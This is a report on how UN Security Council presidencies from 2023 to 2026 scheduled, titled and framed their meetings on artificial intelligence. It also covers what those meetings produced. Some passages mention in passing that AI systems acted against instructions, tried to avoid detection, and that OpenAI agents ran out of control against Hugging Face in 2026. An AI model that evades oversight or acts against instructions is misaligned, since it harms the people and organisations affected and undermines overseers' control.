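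Each of the Council's fifteen members holds the presidency about once every fifteen months, but an elected member serves for only twenty-four. A member whose first turn comes in months 1 to 9 of its term gets a second in months 16 to 24, while one whose first turn comes in months 10 to 15 leaves before its next. If the first turn is equally likely to fall in any of the first fifteen months, an elected member has a 60% chance (nine months in fifteen) of holding the presidency twice and a 40% chance of holding it once.

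The model exactly fits the countries that joined in January 2026. All five stay until the end of 2027 (Reuters, in the Star-Telegram, 2026). By then Bahrain, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo will each have presided twice, and Latvia and Liberia once. The model does not fit the countries that joined a year earlier, because it would have given Pakistan and Panama a second turn. Neither got one, though Denmark and Greece did.

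The yearly change of members explains the difference. Pakistan presided in July 2025 and could have expected its next turn in October 2026. In January 2026, however, all five new members came before Pakistan in alphabetical order, while only two of the five departing members had. This put three more countries ahead of Pakistan and delayed its turn to January 2027, the month after its term ended. France's wait grew by two months in the same way, so seventeen months passed between its presidencies in April 2025 and September 2026.

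The order through mid-2027 is:

| Month | President | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Greece | Elected, to end of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Latvia | Elected, to end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Liberia | Elected, to end of 2027 |
| January 2027 | Portugal | Elected, to end of 2028 |
| February 2027 | Russia | Permanent |
| March 2027 | Trinidad and Tobago | Elected, to end of 2028 |
| April 2027 | United Kingdom | Permanent |
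| May 2027 | United States | Permanent |
| June 2027 | Zimbabwe | Elected, to end of 2028 |
| July 2027 | Austria | Elected, to end of 2028 |

Latvia, which helped France organise an informal dialogue on AI in September 2026, holds its only presidency of this term in November. Anyone who wants an AI meeting in February will have to ask Russia, which holds the presidency that month and has objected most persistently to such meetings. The United Kingdom, which called the first AI meeting, presides in April 2027, during its year at the head of the G20.

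### Choosing a theme

Much of a month's business is not the president's choice, but the president does choose the themes of its signature events, the meetings that mark its month. The Republic of Korea planned one on AI for September 2025. The United States planned two for March 2026, including one on energy and critical minerals, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Plan of Work for March 2026* (2026).

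Governments can try out a theme informally before making it the subject of a signature event. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two Arria-formula meetings on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, the last month of both countries' terms, so neither could follow it up as president. France, Greece and the Republic of Korea hosted the other, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 4 April 2025. Korea called its formal meeting that September, and France called one a year later.

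France held the Council presidency in April 2025 and could have proposed a formal meeting on AI then. Instead it focused on settling crises, protecting civilians and peacekeeping, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, and left AI to the informal format. France had therefore been interested in AI for at least seventeen months when it chaired the meeting with the heads of the AI companies.

### Filling the calendar

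The Secretariat prepares a forecast for the month, covering in particular the matters that earlier decisions may require the Council to take up. The forecast carries a standard warning that the actual programme will depend on events and "the views of members of the Council". The president adds its own meetings, and Note 507 encourages it to discuss the draft programme with the other members well before the month begins.

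The note also encourages each president to circulate a list of written commitments at the start of its month. In its *United Arab Emirates Working Methods Commitments June 2023* (2023), the UAE Mission to the UN promised to engage with every member to resolve differences. This is standard diplomatic language, but these consultations are most of the work of arranging a meeting. A president who learns in advance that three members dislike a theme can change it before it appears on any calendar.

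A presidency has limited time for meetings. Korea counted 44 Council meetings during its June 2024 presidency, or more than two per working day, including nine closed consultations and two Arria-formula meetings (UN Security Council, *Assessment of the work of the Security Council*, 2025). Under Note 507, presidents are now asked to plan Council business for no more than four days a week and normally to leave Fridays to the Council's committees.

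A president can move or drop an AI meeting, but it can't change the date on which sanctions expire. In September 2026 France had to schedule a vote on the Sudan sanctions before they lapsed on 12 September, and another on the panel that monitors the sanctions on Iran. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* gives 26 September as the day the panel's mandate ran out. The Council also had separate meetings on Syria's politics, humanitarian situation and chemical weapons, its regular meeting on the Middle East, and annual meetings with the Arab League and on refugees. Meanwhile, members were holding informal votes on candidates for Secretary-General.

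### Getting the other members to agree

The president normally presents the programme of work on the first working day of the presidency. In September 2024 Slovenia's ambassador, Samuel Žbogar, started with a breakfast for the other ambassadors, according to Building Trust's *Slovenia on the UN Security Council*. After the Council adopted the programme, he told the press about it and Slovenia's signature events. Note 507 also encourages the president to brief all UN members.

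In practice the programme needs every member's agreement, so any member can block it. China and Russia did so in March, June and September 2026. Each time, the draft included a briefing on the work of the 1737 Committee, which oversees the UN sanctions on Iran. China and Russia deny that those sanctions are back in force, and agreeing to the briefing would have suggested that they had conceded the point. Russia's UN mission said in March that the committee's work had only "allegedly resumed", according to Daily Excelsior's *Russia, China Object To US UNSC Presidency’s Programme Of Work Over Iran*. The resolution that set up the committee requires it to report at least every 90 days, which would explain why the dispute recurs each quarter. In August, Denmark's ambassador briefed the press on an ordinary programme of work (Security Council Report, 2026).

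Failure to agree has limited consequences. When the members can't agree, the president circulates an unofficial "plan of work" and publishes it on its own website. The United States did this on 2 March, and that afternoon Melania Trump, the First Lady, chaired the first of its signature events, on children, technology and education in conflict. The only visible effect was that the United States cancelled the usual press briefing.

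In June Colombia also issued a plan of work and kept two signature events, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Plan of Work for June 2026* (2026). From 15 June, Security Council Report's *Programme of Work* (2026) lists the calendar under its normal name again, which may mean the members had settled the matter. The page has ten versions of the June calendar. Even an agreed programme keeps changing, and under Note 507 the president should publish each revision.

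Any one member can block the programme, but stopping a particular meeting takes seven members, enough to leave the president short of nine votes. China and Russia could block the programme over Iran, but they could not stop an AI meeting the same way. A country that opposes an AI meeting and lacks six allies has to bargain over the meeting's details.

A government can bargain over the list of speakers. In June Somalia objected to hearing a UN official at a private meeting about the African Union's mission there, apparently because it did not want the Council discussing its internal politics. A government could object to a company head in the same way, for instance by arguing that other regions should also have a speaker. Note 507 lends that argument some support because it recognizes the value of hearing "a variety of briefers".

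The title is also negotiable. The British meeting in July 2023 was titled "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security". A sceptic might well ask for a title like this, because it lets a speaker who sees no threat talk about the opportunities instead.

Members can also argue about the format. Security Council Report first described Korea's 2025 meeting as a high-level briefing, but it took place as an open debate, which let states outside the Council take part. An unpopular proposal can end up as only an informal dialogue or an Arria-formula meeting.

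Finally, the president may reassure doubtful members by not asking for a text. As a compromise, Note 507 allows the Council to adopt the text of an open debate on a later date. The delay gives members time to use what they heard in the debate, but they may lose interest before the text is adopted.

### Why thematic meetings rarely go to a vote

The bargaining is normally over by the time the president opens the meeting. In July 2023 the Council's British president read out the provisional agenda and then, without anyone else speaking, said "The agenda is adopted", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. In September 2025 Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed the invited speakers and, as nobody objected, declared the matter decided, according to a United Nations transcript. He then drew attention to Korea's concept paper, which its ambassador had sent six days earlier.

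A member that doubted the Council should discuss AI could have asked for a vote on either occasion. The main reason not to is that it would lose without six allies. A defeat would also put on record how few members agreed with it. If it lets the meeting go ahead, it can speak there and argue that the topic does not belong in the Council, as Russia's delegate did in 2023.

The stakes are also low, since a meeting under the usual umbrella item commits nobody to a second one. A briefing on human rights in North Korea, by contrast, accuses a particular government, which gives that government's allies a reason to oppose it. An AI meeting would be more likely to face similar opposition if its title named a country or a company.

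Members also have reason not to object to each other's signature events, since a country that forces a vote on another's event can expect the same treatment during its own presidency. This probably restrains elected members more than permanent ones, because an elected member may get only one presidency in which to hold its main event. The effect is hard to prove because governments rarely say that they kept quiet for this reason.

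Objections may be common even though votes are rare, because a president who counts fewer than nine supporters has good reason to drop the meeting or make it informal before anyone outside the Council hears of it. Nobody knows how many AI meetings have been dropped or made informal in this way.

### The value of September

September is the best month to preside if a government wants senior leaders to attend. Leaders come to New York for the General Assembly's general debate, which in 2026 ran from 22 to 28 September, and the Council meets a short walk away. Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that several governments sent their head of state or foreign minister to a Council meeting in September 2025 because they were already in the city. Lee came to chair the debate on AI, which began on 24 September and continued over the next two days.

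The speaking order also gives members a small incentive to send a minister. Under Note 507, the Council draws lots for the order in which its members speak, but when high-level representatives attend, it then adjusts the list by rank. A foreign minister therefore speaks before an ambassador, which helps a minister who has other meetings to attend.

An elected member has about a 2 in 15 (13%) chance of presiding in September, because its term includes two Septembers and one of the fifteen members presides in each. Korea presided in September 2025 and France in September 2026, and both used the month to address AI. China is due to preside in September 2027 and could also choose AI, perhaps to promote its new organisation in Shanghai.

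The disadvantage of September is that an AI meeting has to compete with other meetings for leaders' attendance. Meetings on wars attract leaders at least as much as meetings on AI do, and in the same week in 2025 the Council also held one at which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy represented Ukraine. Holding the meeting in September also doesn't guarantee that everyone comes in person. In 2026 Altman spoke in the Council chamber, but Amodei and Delangue joined by video.

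### How the September 2026 meeting came about

France did not announce a formal meeting on AI safety when its presidency began. The published record shows the idea becoming public two weeks later:

- **1 September.** The French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, presented France's plans to the press. The members had failed to agree on a programme of work because China and Russia objected to the Iran briefing and to discussing the future of the panel on Iran, so France circulated its own plan, El Balad reported. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color noticed a Council session set for 23 September, the day after President Emmanuel Macron was due to address the General Assembly. France would not name its theme. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform had reported that it would be Ukraine, and Bonnafont declined to give details.
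- **2 September.** France and Latvia were due to hold an informal interactive dialogue on AI in resolving conflicts. Bonnafont said it would cover the monitoring of ceasefires, peacekeeping and the fight against disinformation.
- **9 September.** Bonnafont spoke about his priorities at a New York research organisation. The event notice, the Council on Foreign Relations' *France’s UN Security Council Presidency Priorities* (2026), mentioned Palestine and Ukraine but not AI.
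- **11 September.** The Council marked 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington with a meeting on terrorism, at which speakers were expected to discuss militants' use of AI and drones. The members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Negotiations over it had reportedly been tense, partly because of new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).
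- **14 September.** A French diplomatic source told reporters that the Council would meet on AI safety the following week. The date was still open, according to an AFP report in Estado de Minas' *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026). President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax the same day. The headline in Boursorama's *IA* (2026) the next morning still called the meeting "potential".
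- **22 September.** A French official named the four briefers, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman's participation had become public the week before.
- **23 September.** The Council held the meeting, with the French foreign minister in the chair.

AI may have taken the slot France had left without a theme, and perhaps pushed out Ukraine. The dates match, and a president who refuses to name a theme can change it without embarrassment. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish report, calls the AI meeting a special session convened by France, which would fit a late choice.

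But on 14 September, two weeks after ABC Color gave a date for the unnamed session, the French source said the AI meeting had no date yet. If France had already decided to use that slot for it, either the source was being vague or the session's date had become uncertain. France may instead have added a second meeting. The Council can hold more than one in a day, and in 2025 it held a meeting on AI and another with Zelenskyy in the same week.

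The theme of the unnamed session was also not confirmed on 1 September. Bonnafont neither confirmed nor denied Ukrinform's exclusive report, although El Balad also expected a meeting on Ukraine during leaders' week. A swap is a reasonable guess because the dates match, but neither France's statements nor the news reports establish it. Xinhua says only that France initiated the AI meeting as president during the General Assembly's high-level period.

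The change in the meeting's subject is clearer than the change in its slot. At the start of the month, France's AI event was about using AI to help keep the peace. By 14 September, French diplomats were describing AI as an "existential threat" to world security. AFP linked the new meeting to the attention AI safety had gained in the preceding weeks, when heads of large AI companies had called for regulation to slow development. On 12 September, two days before the French source spoke, Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace.

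A president can therefore arrange an AI meeting in about nine days, at least when it already has an interest in the subject and the necessary people are in New York or can join by video. However, France's short notice in 2026 left other governments little more than a week to prepare a position, whereas Korea had given them several weeks by announcing its AI debate before its month began. The members had also just struggled to agree on a few words about new technology in the terrorism statement.

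## How each presidency has framed AI

France had little more than a week in September 2026 to choose a topic for its AI meeting, and it chose the risk that AI systems might escape human control. No earlier president had focused a formal meeting on that risk. In 2023 the United Kingdom had asked about AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and in November 2026 Latvia asked how technology is changing the way conflicts end.

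A president steers a meeting through its title, the questions in the concept note, the choice of briefers and the rank of the person in the chair. Speakers can still say what they like, and presidents hardly ever interrupt them for going off topic.

### What each tool does

A meeting's title probably has most of its effect beforehand, when governments prepare their speeches. A foreign ministry invited to discuss "artificial intelligence" may ask the country's technology ministry for a draft, but it is more likely to send an invitation to discuss "conflict resolution" to its own peacekeeping desk.

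The concept note goes further by giving those officials questions to answer. Security Council Report reproduces four from the Republic of Korea's note for its September 2025 debate. Korea asked how states could use AI, and guide its development, to advance peace. It asked how the Council could help ensure that AI complies with international law and supports work such as conflict prevention and peace operations. It also asked how the Council could strengthen other international efforts on responsible AI. Only one of the four questions was about danger. It asked "What are the most immediate risks posed by the misuse of AI" and how the Council could address them with its existing tools and mandates.

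In that question, "misuse" implies a person who uses AI badly, and "immediate" excludes anything that may be years away. Loss of control fits neither word very well, so a diplomat could have answered all four questions conscientiously without mentioning it.

Briefers speak before the members do and supply facts that most delegations don't have. They have limited influence on the speeches that follow, because delegations usually arrive with their statements written. But the briefers' names tend to come out before the meeting, so delegations know what to prepare for. Briefers also attract much of the press coverage. Most headlines about the September 2026 meeting were about the heads of the AI companies, although governments spoke as well.

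The chair's rank affects who else attends. When President Lee Jae Myung opened Korea's debate, he welcomed other presidents and prime ministers to the chamber, according to a United Nations transcript. Leaders draw attention to a meeting, but they seldom discuss how to test an AI model or what counts as an incident. A very senior chair probably makes a meeting less technical, unless the briefers supply the detail.

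### The five meetings compared

The table covers the four formal meetings on AI and Latvia's debate, which also took in drones and other technologies.

| President and date | Title | Format and chair | Briefers | What the president wanted discussed | Risks that dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 18 July 2023 | Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security | Briefing; James Cleverly, foreign secretary | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | AI's benefits and dangers, and how to govern it globally | Disinformation, weapons, repression |
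| United States, 19 December 2024 | Artificial intelligence | Briefing; Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) | AI's benefits and its misuse | Military use, surveillance, disinformation |
| Republic of Korea, from 24 September 2025 | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security | Open debate; President Lee Jae Myung | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal); Yejin Choi (Stanford University) | Four questions, mostly on using AI responsibly for peace | Military misuse, unequal access to AI |
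| France, 23 September 2026 | Artificial intelligence and international security | Briefing; Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Bengio (UN scientific panel); Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | How AI escaping control could threaten states | Loss of control, biological weapons, concentration of power |
| Latvia, 24 November 2026 | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change | Open debate; President Edgars Rinkēvičs | Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric (Red Cross); Jenna Russo (International Peace Institute); Frederick Humphries (Microsoft) | Technology at every stage from early warning to recovery after a war | Autonomous weapons, disinformation, harm to civilians |

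The Korean and French titles differ by only two words, "peace and", yet the meetings had quite different subjects. France framed its meeting mostly through its guests and what diplomats told reporters. Latvia relied more on its title, which made conflict resolution the subject and technology the background, and did not mention AI.

The three permanent members held briefings chaired by a foreign minister, while the two elected members held open debates chaired by their heads of state. The American briefing had 19 speakers and just over two hours of speeches, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Korea's debate took three sittings, and the UN recordings run to about seven hours. Latvia's debate drew 85 states and six international organisations, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

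This difference in format helps explain the difference in subject. An open debate needs a theme on which dozens of governments have something to say, and few of them have a leading AI developer at home. A briefing for fifteen members can have a narrower theme. Elected members may also prefer open debates because they give the states that elected them a chance to speak.

### Broad subjects in 2023 and 2024

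At the British meeting, the Council's first on AI, Cleverly presented the technology as a source of hope as well as danger. He said that AI could help address climate change and boost economies, and called for global governance "because AI knows no borders", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

The British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so a meeting title limited to safety would have suited its plans. It presumably chose a broader one because no president had tried the subject before and Russia doubted that the Council should discuss it.

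The outside briefers were carefully chosen for balance. Clark had co-founded an American AI company, and Zeng worked at a Chinese state research academy. Clark told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. Altman, the head of a rival company, made much the same point in the chamber three years later.

The United States chose a still wider title in December 2024, at the end of President Biden's term. The speakers included LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might escape human control, and Li, a pioneer of image recognition who was also more interested in AI's practical effects than in distant catastrophes. Guterres gave most of the warnings, which concerned algorithms that help armies choose targets and the need to keep AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons.

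With these guests, a delegation that knew little about AI could have left thinking that only a minority worried about loss of control, while one that attended only the French meeting would have thought the opposite. AI systems had become much more capable between the two meetings, but the presidents had also invited people with different opinions.

### Professors in 2025

Korea had held an open debate on cybersecurity during its 2024 presidency, and its ambassador recalled that debate when he presented the new theme to the press. He said governments had to consider how to maximise AI's benefits while minimising its risks, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*. Korea and the Netherlands had also launched a series of international conferences on military AI, and Korea used its concept note to invite members to share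 good practice in military applications.

In an early notice, Security Council Report expected one briefer from industry and one from academia. Both turned out to be professors, making this the only one of the five meetings without a company representative. Members could hear about the state of research, but nobody present could tell them what a particular company had built or how it had tested it.

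Bengio highlighted three risks from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that he chairs: the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people want and may eventually escape their control. Korea's questions had not mentioned loss of control. Bengio asked governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

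Choi moved further from the questions. She asked for public money for risky research, data and computing power that poorer countries could share, and fellowships to train researchers, none of which the Council can provide. Guterres stayed closer to the theme by addressing the use of force, regulation and false information in conflicts, but his last priority was also to help poorer countries build their own AI skills.

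Lee's speech was as balanced as his concept note. He borrowed a comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator or a companion, and warned that a technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" between countries. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* quotes him recalling that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding. He used this history to introduce a debate that covered AI's benefits as much as its dangers, while France used the same nuclear comparison a year later to argue for regulation.

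### Three subjects in one French presidency

When the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, presented his programme for the month to the press on 1 September 2026, he listed three thematic meetings, on terrorism, refugees and AI in conflict resolution. The refugee meeting had little to do with technology, and he did not list the meeting with the company heads.

Three weeks before France asked the Council to consider AI as a danger to states' security, Bonnafont, the French ambassador, described AI as a matter for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations transcript, when asked about leaders' week he said that he had already spoken at length about peace and security in the Council, and then named AI, climate change and development among the global affairs that the Assembly would discuss. He did say later in the press conference that new technologies fuel new threats to peace.

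France had scheduled an informal dialogue with Latvia for 2 September that was to treat AI mainly as a tool for peacemakers. On this view, the UN needs better tools and people who know how to use them. Disinformation was the only danger among Bonnafont's examples, and he mentioned it as something to fight. A private dialogue without a formal record suited such practical matters.

On 11 September, AI was due to come up as a tool for terrorists, alongside drones and encrypted platforms, according to Global Issues. This was the easiest of the three subjects to fit into the Council's work, because the Council already had a counter-terrorism committee and resolution 1373 already set general duties for all states. Members could discuss AI without deciding anything new about the Council's role.

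The 23 September meeting concerned AI acting in ways no human intended. A European diplomat said its main concern was loss of control, according to The Straits Times. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Barrot told the members that people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks must keep pace with advances in AI's capabilities, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

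Each of these subjects needs a different remedy. A peacekeeping mission can buy better software, and police can arrest a terrorist, but a government that wants to prevent loss of control over AI has to regulate the developer. Regulation is the remedy most likely to cause an argument with the United States, and France had started the month with less contentious subjects.

France announced the AI safety meeting only in the middle of the month, so it would be wrong to infer that it had planned an escalation. The sequence is better evidence of how quickly a president can change its framing in response to events.

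### Company heads beside a scientist

France listed Bengio first among its speakers, ahead of Altman, Amodei and Delangue. The list did not include Guterres, who briefed the other four meetings. Bengio was therefore the only briefer with a UN role, as co-chair of the panel that the General Assembly had created.

Bengio's three risks were nearly the same as in 2025: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Events since that meeting had made his tone more urgent, and he could now point to systems that had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that "the dangers are real and imminent". His two appearances suggest that a president gets a good part of its framing by inviting someone whose views are already known.

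Altman warned about concentrated power and loss of control. He said that OpenAI had slowed its own development because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Amodei focused on how fast AI was improving. He said that four years earlier his company's AI could barely write a line of code, and now it wrote most of the code at Anthropic. He expected another year or two of similar progress, or perhaps less, to produce what he called a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also told the members that loss of control was serious enough to concern the Council, not only economy or telecommunications ministries, which supported France's framing of the issue.

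Delangue was the least comfortable with the theme. His company had been the victim of the summer's best-known incident, but he thought the greater danger was unequal access to powerful AI, for instance between attackers and defenders. He wanted companies to share the complete record of what their AI agents had done and asked for more open-source tools. Xinhua reports that he also warned against fear-based narratives, talk of AI as if it were a person, and science fiction imagery.

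Barrot nevertheless compared the state of AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew, and to the beginning of the atomic age. A president can choose the briefers, but it doesn't have to take their advice. (In November, Latvia's president said that nobody wanted *The Terminator* to come true.)

Company heads know things about their systems that no professor does, and they can make commitments on the spot. They also have products to sell and competitors to worry about. Amodei used part of his time to present a scientific discovery Anthropic had just announced. Delangue, whose company hosts openly shared models, recommended open-source tools. Altman and Amodei asked for common standards for testing advanced models, which their own companies can meet more easily than a small rival can. These interests don't make their warnings false, and Bengio, who had no product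 to sell, agreed with much of what they said. Still, it was unusual for two of the four people describing a danger to run companies that were building the technology behind it.

The choice of briefers also narrowed the discussion. None of them spoke for an army, the laws of war or people living in a conflict, so military AI had no advocate or critic among them.

No Chinese company briefed the Council that day. The French official's list, which The Brussels Times published on 22 September, has the same four names as the list of invited speakers that Xinhua published after the meeting. France may also have approached a Chinese firm that declined or could not take part, but neither list is evidence that one accepted. China's ambassador spoke for his government.

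Chinese AI came up anyway. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Council Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools restricted what it could do. This was awkward for the United States and complicated the meeting's theme, since an American system was out of control and a Chinese one helped to stop it. Council members could have asked a Chinese developer how its models were tested and whether fewer restrictions also made them easier to misuse. The British guest list in 2023 had at least included a Chinese researcher.

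### The Red Cross and Latvia's debate

In its first presidency, Latvia returned to conflict resolution, the subject of the dialogue it had organised with France in September. Its November debate covered every stage of a conflict, from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). It also covered autonomous and uncrewed systems, including the drones being used in Ukraine and elsewhere.

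The ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, reassured doubtful governments before the debate. She told reporters that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which remained a task for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Governments could therefore take part without appearing to accept a new role for the Council.

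The choice of Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, directed attention to civilians and the laws of war. Her organisation helps victims of armed conflict and promotes the Geneva Conventions, which limit what armies may do. She and Guterres had jointly called in October 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, so two of Latvia's four briefers already agreed on one of the most disputed questions in the debate. Russo directed research at an institute that studies peace operations, and Humphries talked about cyber attacks. Technology companies were still represented, but less than in September, and by a large software supplier rather than a company known mainly for its AI models.

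Rinkēvičs spoke about weapons that choose and attack targets so quickly that a person has little time to assess the situation. He said that states and people are responsible for decisions, whatever algorithm they use, and that international law applies to every weapon. He also mentioned respect for sovereignty and the ban on the use of force, which a Latvian president would have had reason to raise while Russia was at war with Ukraine. According to Mixnews, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia, he said his country's drone-defence industry is growing fast.

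Rinkēvičs kept part of the September theme in Latvia's debate. He wanted developers to test AI models before releasing them, with independent assessments and an exchange of information about incidents. Altman, Amodei and Bengio had asked for similar things two months earlier. Rinkēvičs gave these proposals only a few sentences in a speech about war.

### Informal meetings and other presidencies

Governments have used Arria-formula meetings for narrower subjects. According to Security Council Report, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one in December 2023 on how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. That June, the Emirates and the United Kingdom had sponsored a Council resolution on tolerance that dealt with hate speech as a cause of conflict. The December meeting extended that theme to AI, covering how people use the technology but not systems acting on their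 own.

France, Greece and Korea hosted a meeting on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025. This phrase appeals to governments with very different opinions, because almost nobody favours unsafe AI, and it doesn't specify whether safety means reliable software for peacekeepers or strict controls on developers. On 23 October 2026, during its presidency, Greece set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security with Latvia. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported that the group would hold its first meeting in November under Latvia's presidency.

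The expert group's name takes the same approach as Latvia's title. "Technology" covers AI, cyber attacks and drones, so members can keep attending its meetings whichever of these is in the news.

The United States framed technology differently during its March 2026 presidency, when Melania Trump chaired a meeting on children, technology and education in conflict. The title linked technology to education rather than to loss of control or the battlefield. The American government could therefore hold this meeting in March and reject global governance of AI in September without contradicting itself.

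### Whether speakers followed the president

Some governments more or less ignore a president's questions and read out their standing positions, which makes the questions matter less. In 2023, when the United Kingdom asked about AI's opportunities and risks for peace, the American delegate warned against using AI to censor or repress people, which was already a theme of US foreign policy. In Korea's debate, France's delegate drew attention to the Global Partnership on AI, which France had launched with Canada, according to the United Nations.

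Unequal access to AI was one of the main concerns that members raised, along with military misuse and the need for global rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. It was not among Korea's four questions, but developing countries had wanted to discuss it for years, and the broad theme gave them the opportunity.

The clearest example is Michael Kratsios's speech for the United States in September 2026. His rejection of a "globalist scheme of control" repeated almost word for word what President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before. That part of the speech was settled before the briefers spoke, so they could not have affected it. Kratsios also said that fast progress at the frontier of AI was no reason to pause, and that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". In these remarks he was answering people who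 wanted regulation, and he said little about what a government should do when a system escapes control.

Russia's deputy ambassador accepted part of the French theme, agreeing that humans must control what AI does. But he said that each state should choose its own controls and that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and intergovernmental. The word "intergovernmental" was aimed at the meeting itself, which three company executives had helped to open. According to Hürriyet Daily News, China's Fu Cong asked for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, which suited a meeting on loss of control. He also repeated China's usual request for equal attention to development and security.

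Ed Miliband, for the United Kingdom, was the most responsive. He told the Council that technology leaders were saying plainly that preventing disasters could not be left to them, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". But Britain had favoured a Council role since 2023, so the briefers gave him a better argument for a position his government already held.

Speakers in the November debate also varied in how closely they kept to the president's subject. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, began with it, describing how AI tools and satellite images could help the UN with early warning, mediation and the safety of peacekeepers. He then turned to terrorists' use of AI, countries that deny technology to others, and India's progress in digital infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*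 (2026). Vietnam's representative kept closer to the theme, arguing that technology could support mediation and peacekeeping but could not replace political dialogue, according to SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026).

Governments seem to choose among their existing positions to suit the president's theme. India had views on early warning, terrorism and access to technology before Latvia's debate on conflict resolution, but that theme gave it a reason to begin with early warning. The president can influence which views a government emphasises, and perhaps their order, but there is much less evidence that a concept note or a briefer has made a government adopt a new view.

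September and November 2026 offer the best comparison because the meetings were only two months apart and the Council had the same fifteen members. In September, the briefers and many of the reports concentrated on loss of control. In November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, Guterres and the governments worried mainly that misuse of technology would intensify wars, spread disinformation and endanger civilians. OpenAI's agents were still as alarming as they had been in September, so Latvia's choice of subject is the most likely reason for the change. Dozens of other states also spoke in November, and SGGP may have selected the points closest to Vietnam's own speech. But if the summer's incidents had been enough to determine what governments discussed, loss of control should have been much more prominent in Latvia's debate.

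## What the Council's AI meetings have produced

As of December 2026, the Security Council has adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. Its members have agreed on a few texts that deal with technology, but these came from meetings on peacekeeping, science and terrorism. In October 2026, ten of the fifteen members launched an informal expert group on technology.

### Five meetings without a text

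By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a theme in its own right, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Switzerland drafted that text, a statement on science, in 2024. The British, American and Korean meetings on AI had therefore produced neither a resolution nor a presidential statement. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025) supports this for the Korean debate. It lists that month's resolutions and failed drafts, but for AI it gives only the dates, the chair and the briefers.

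The only evidence that the French and Latvian meetings later in 2026 produced no text is that nobody reported one. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use of emerging* (2026), for instance, summarises the concerns governments raised in Latvia's debate and mentions no decision. A first presidential statement on AI would have been news, and Latvia had told reporters beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules. There are no reports of a press statement after any of the five meetings either.

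A president can also circulate its own summary of a debate without anyone's approval. If one of the five presidents did so, the summary would be that country's account and would commit nobody else.

AI is not unusual in this respect. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, and nearly two-thirds of them were Arria-formula meetings, which can't adopt anything. Most of the formal meetings also ended without a text.

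### How a president turns a debate into a statement

On many subjects, one Council member, known as the penholder, routinely drafts the texts. AI has no established penholder, so if the country holding the presidency wants a statement, it drafts one itself. Its diplomats usually write a first draft before the meeting and send it to the other fourteen members, whose specialists review it line by line and consult their capitals.

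When the drafters think they are close to agreement, they put the text "under silence", which means it is agreed unless a member objects by a set deadline. A member that objects "breaks silence", and the talks resume.

A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members because the president issues it in the name of the whole Council. There is no vote in which a member could abstain, so the drafters must satisfy every member that objects or drop the statement.

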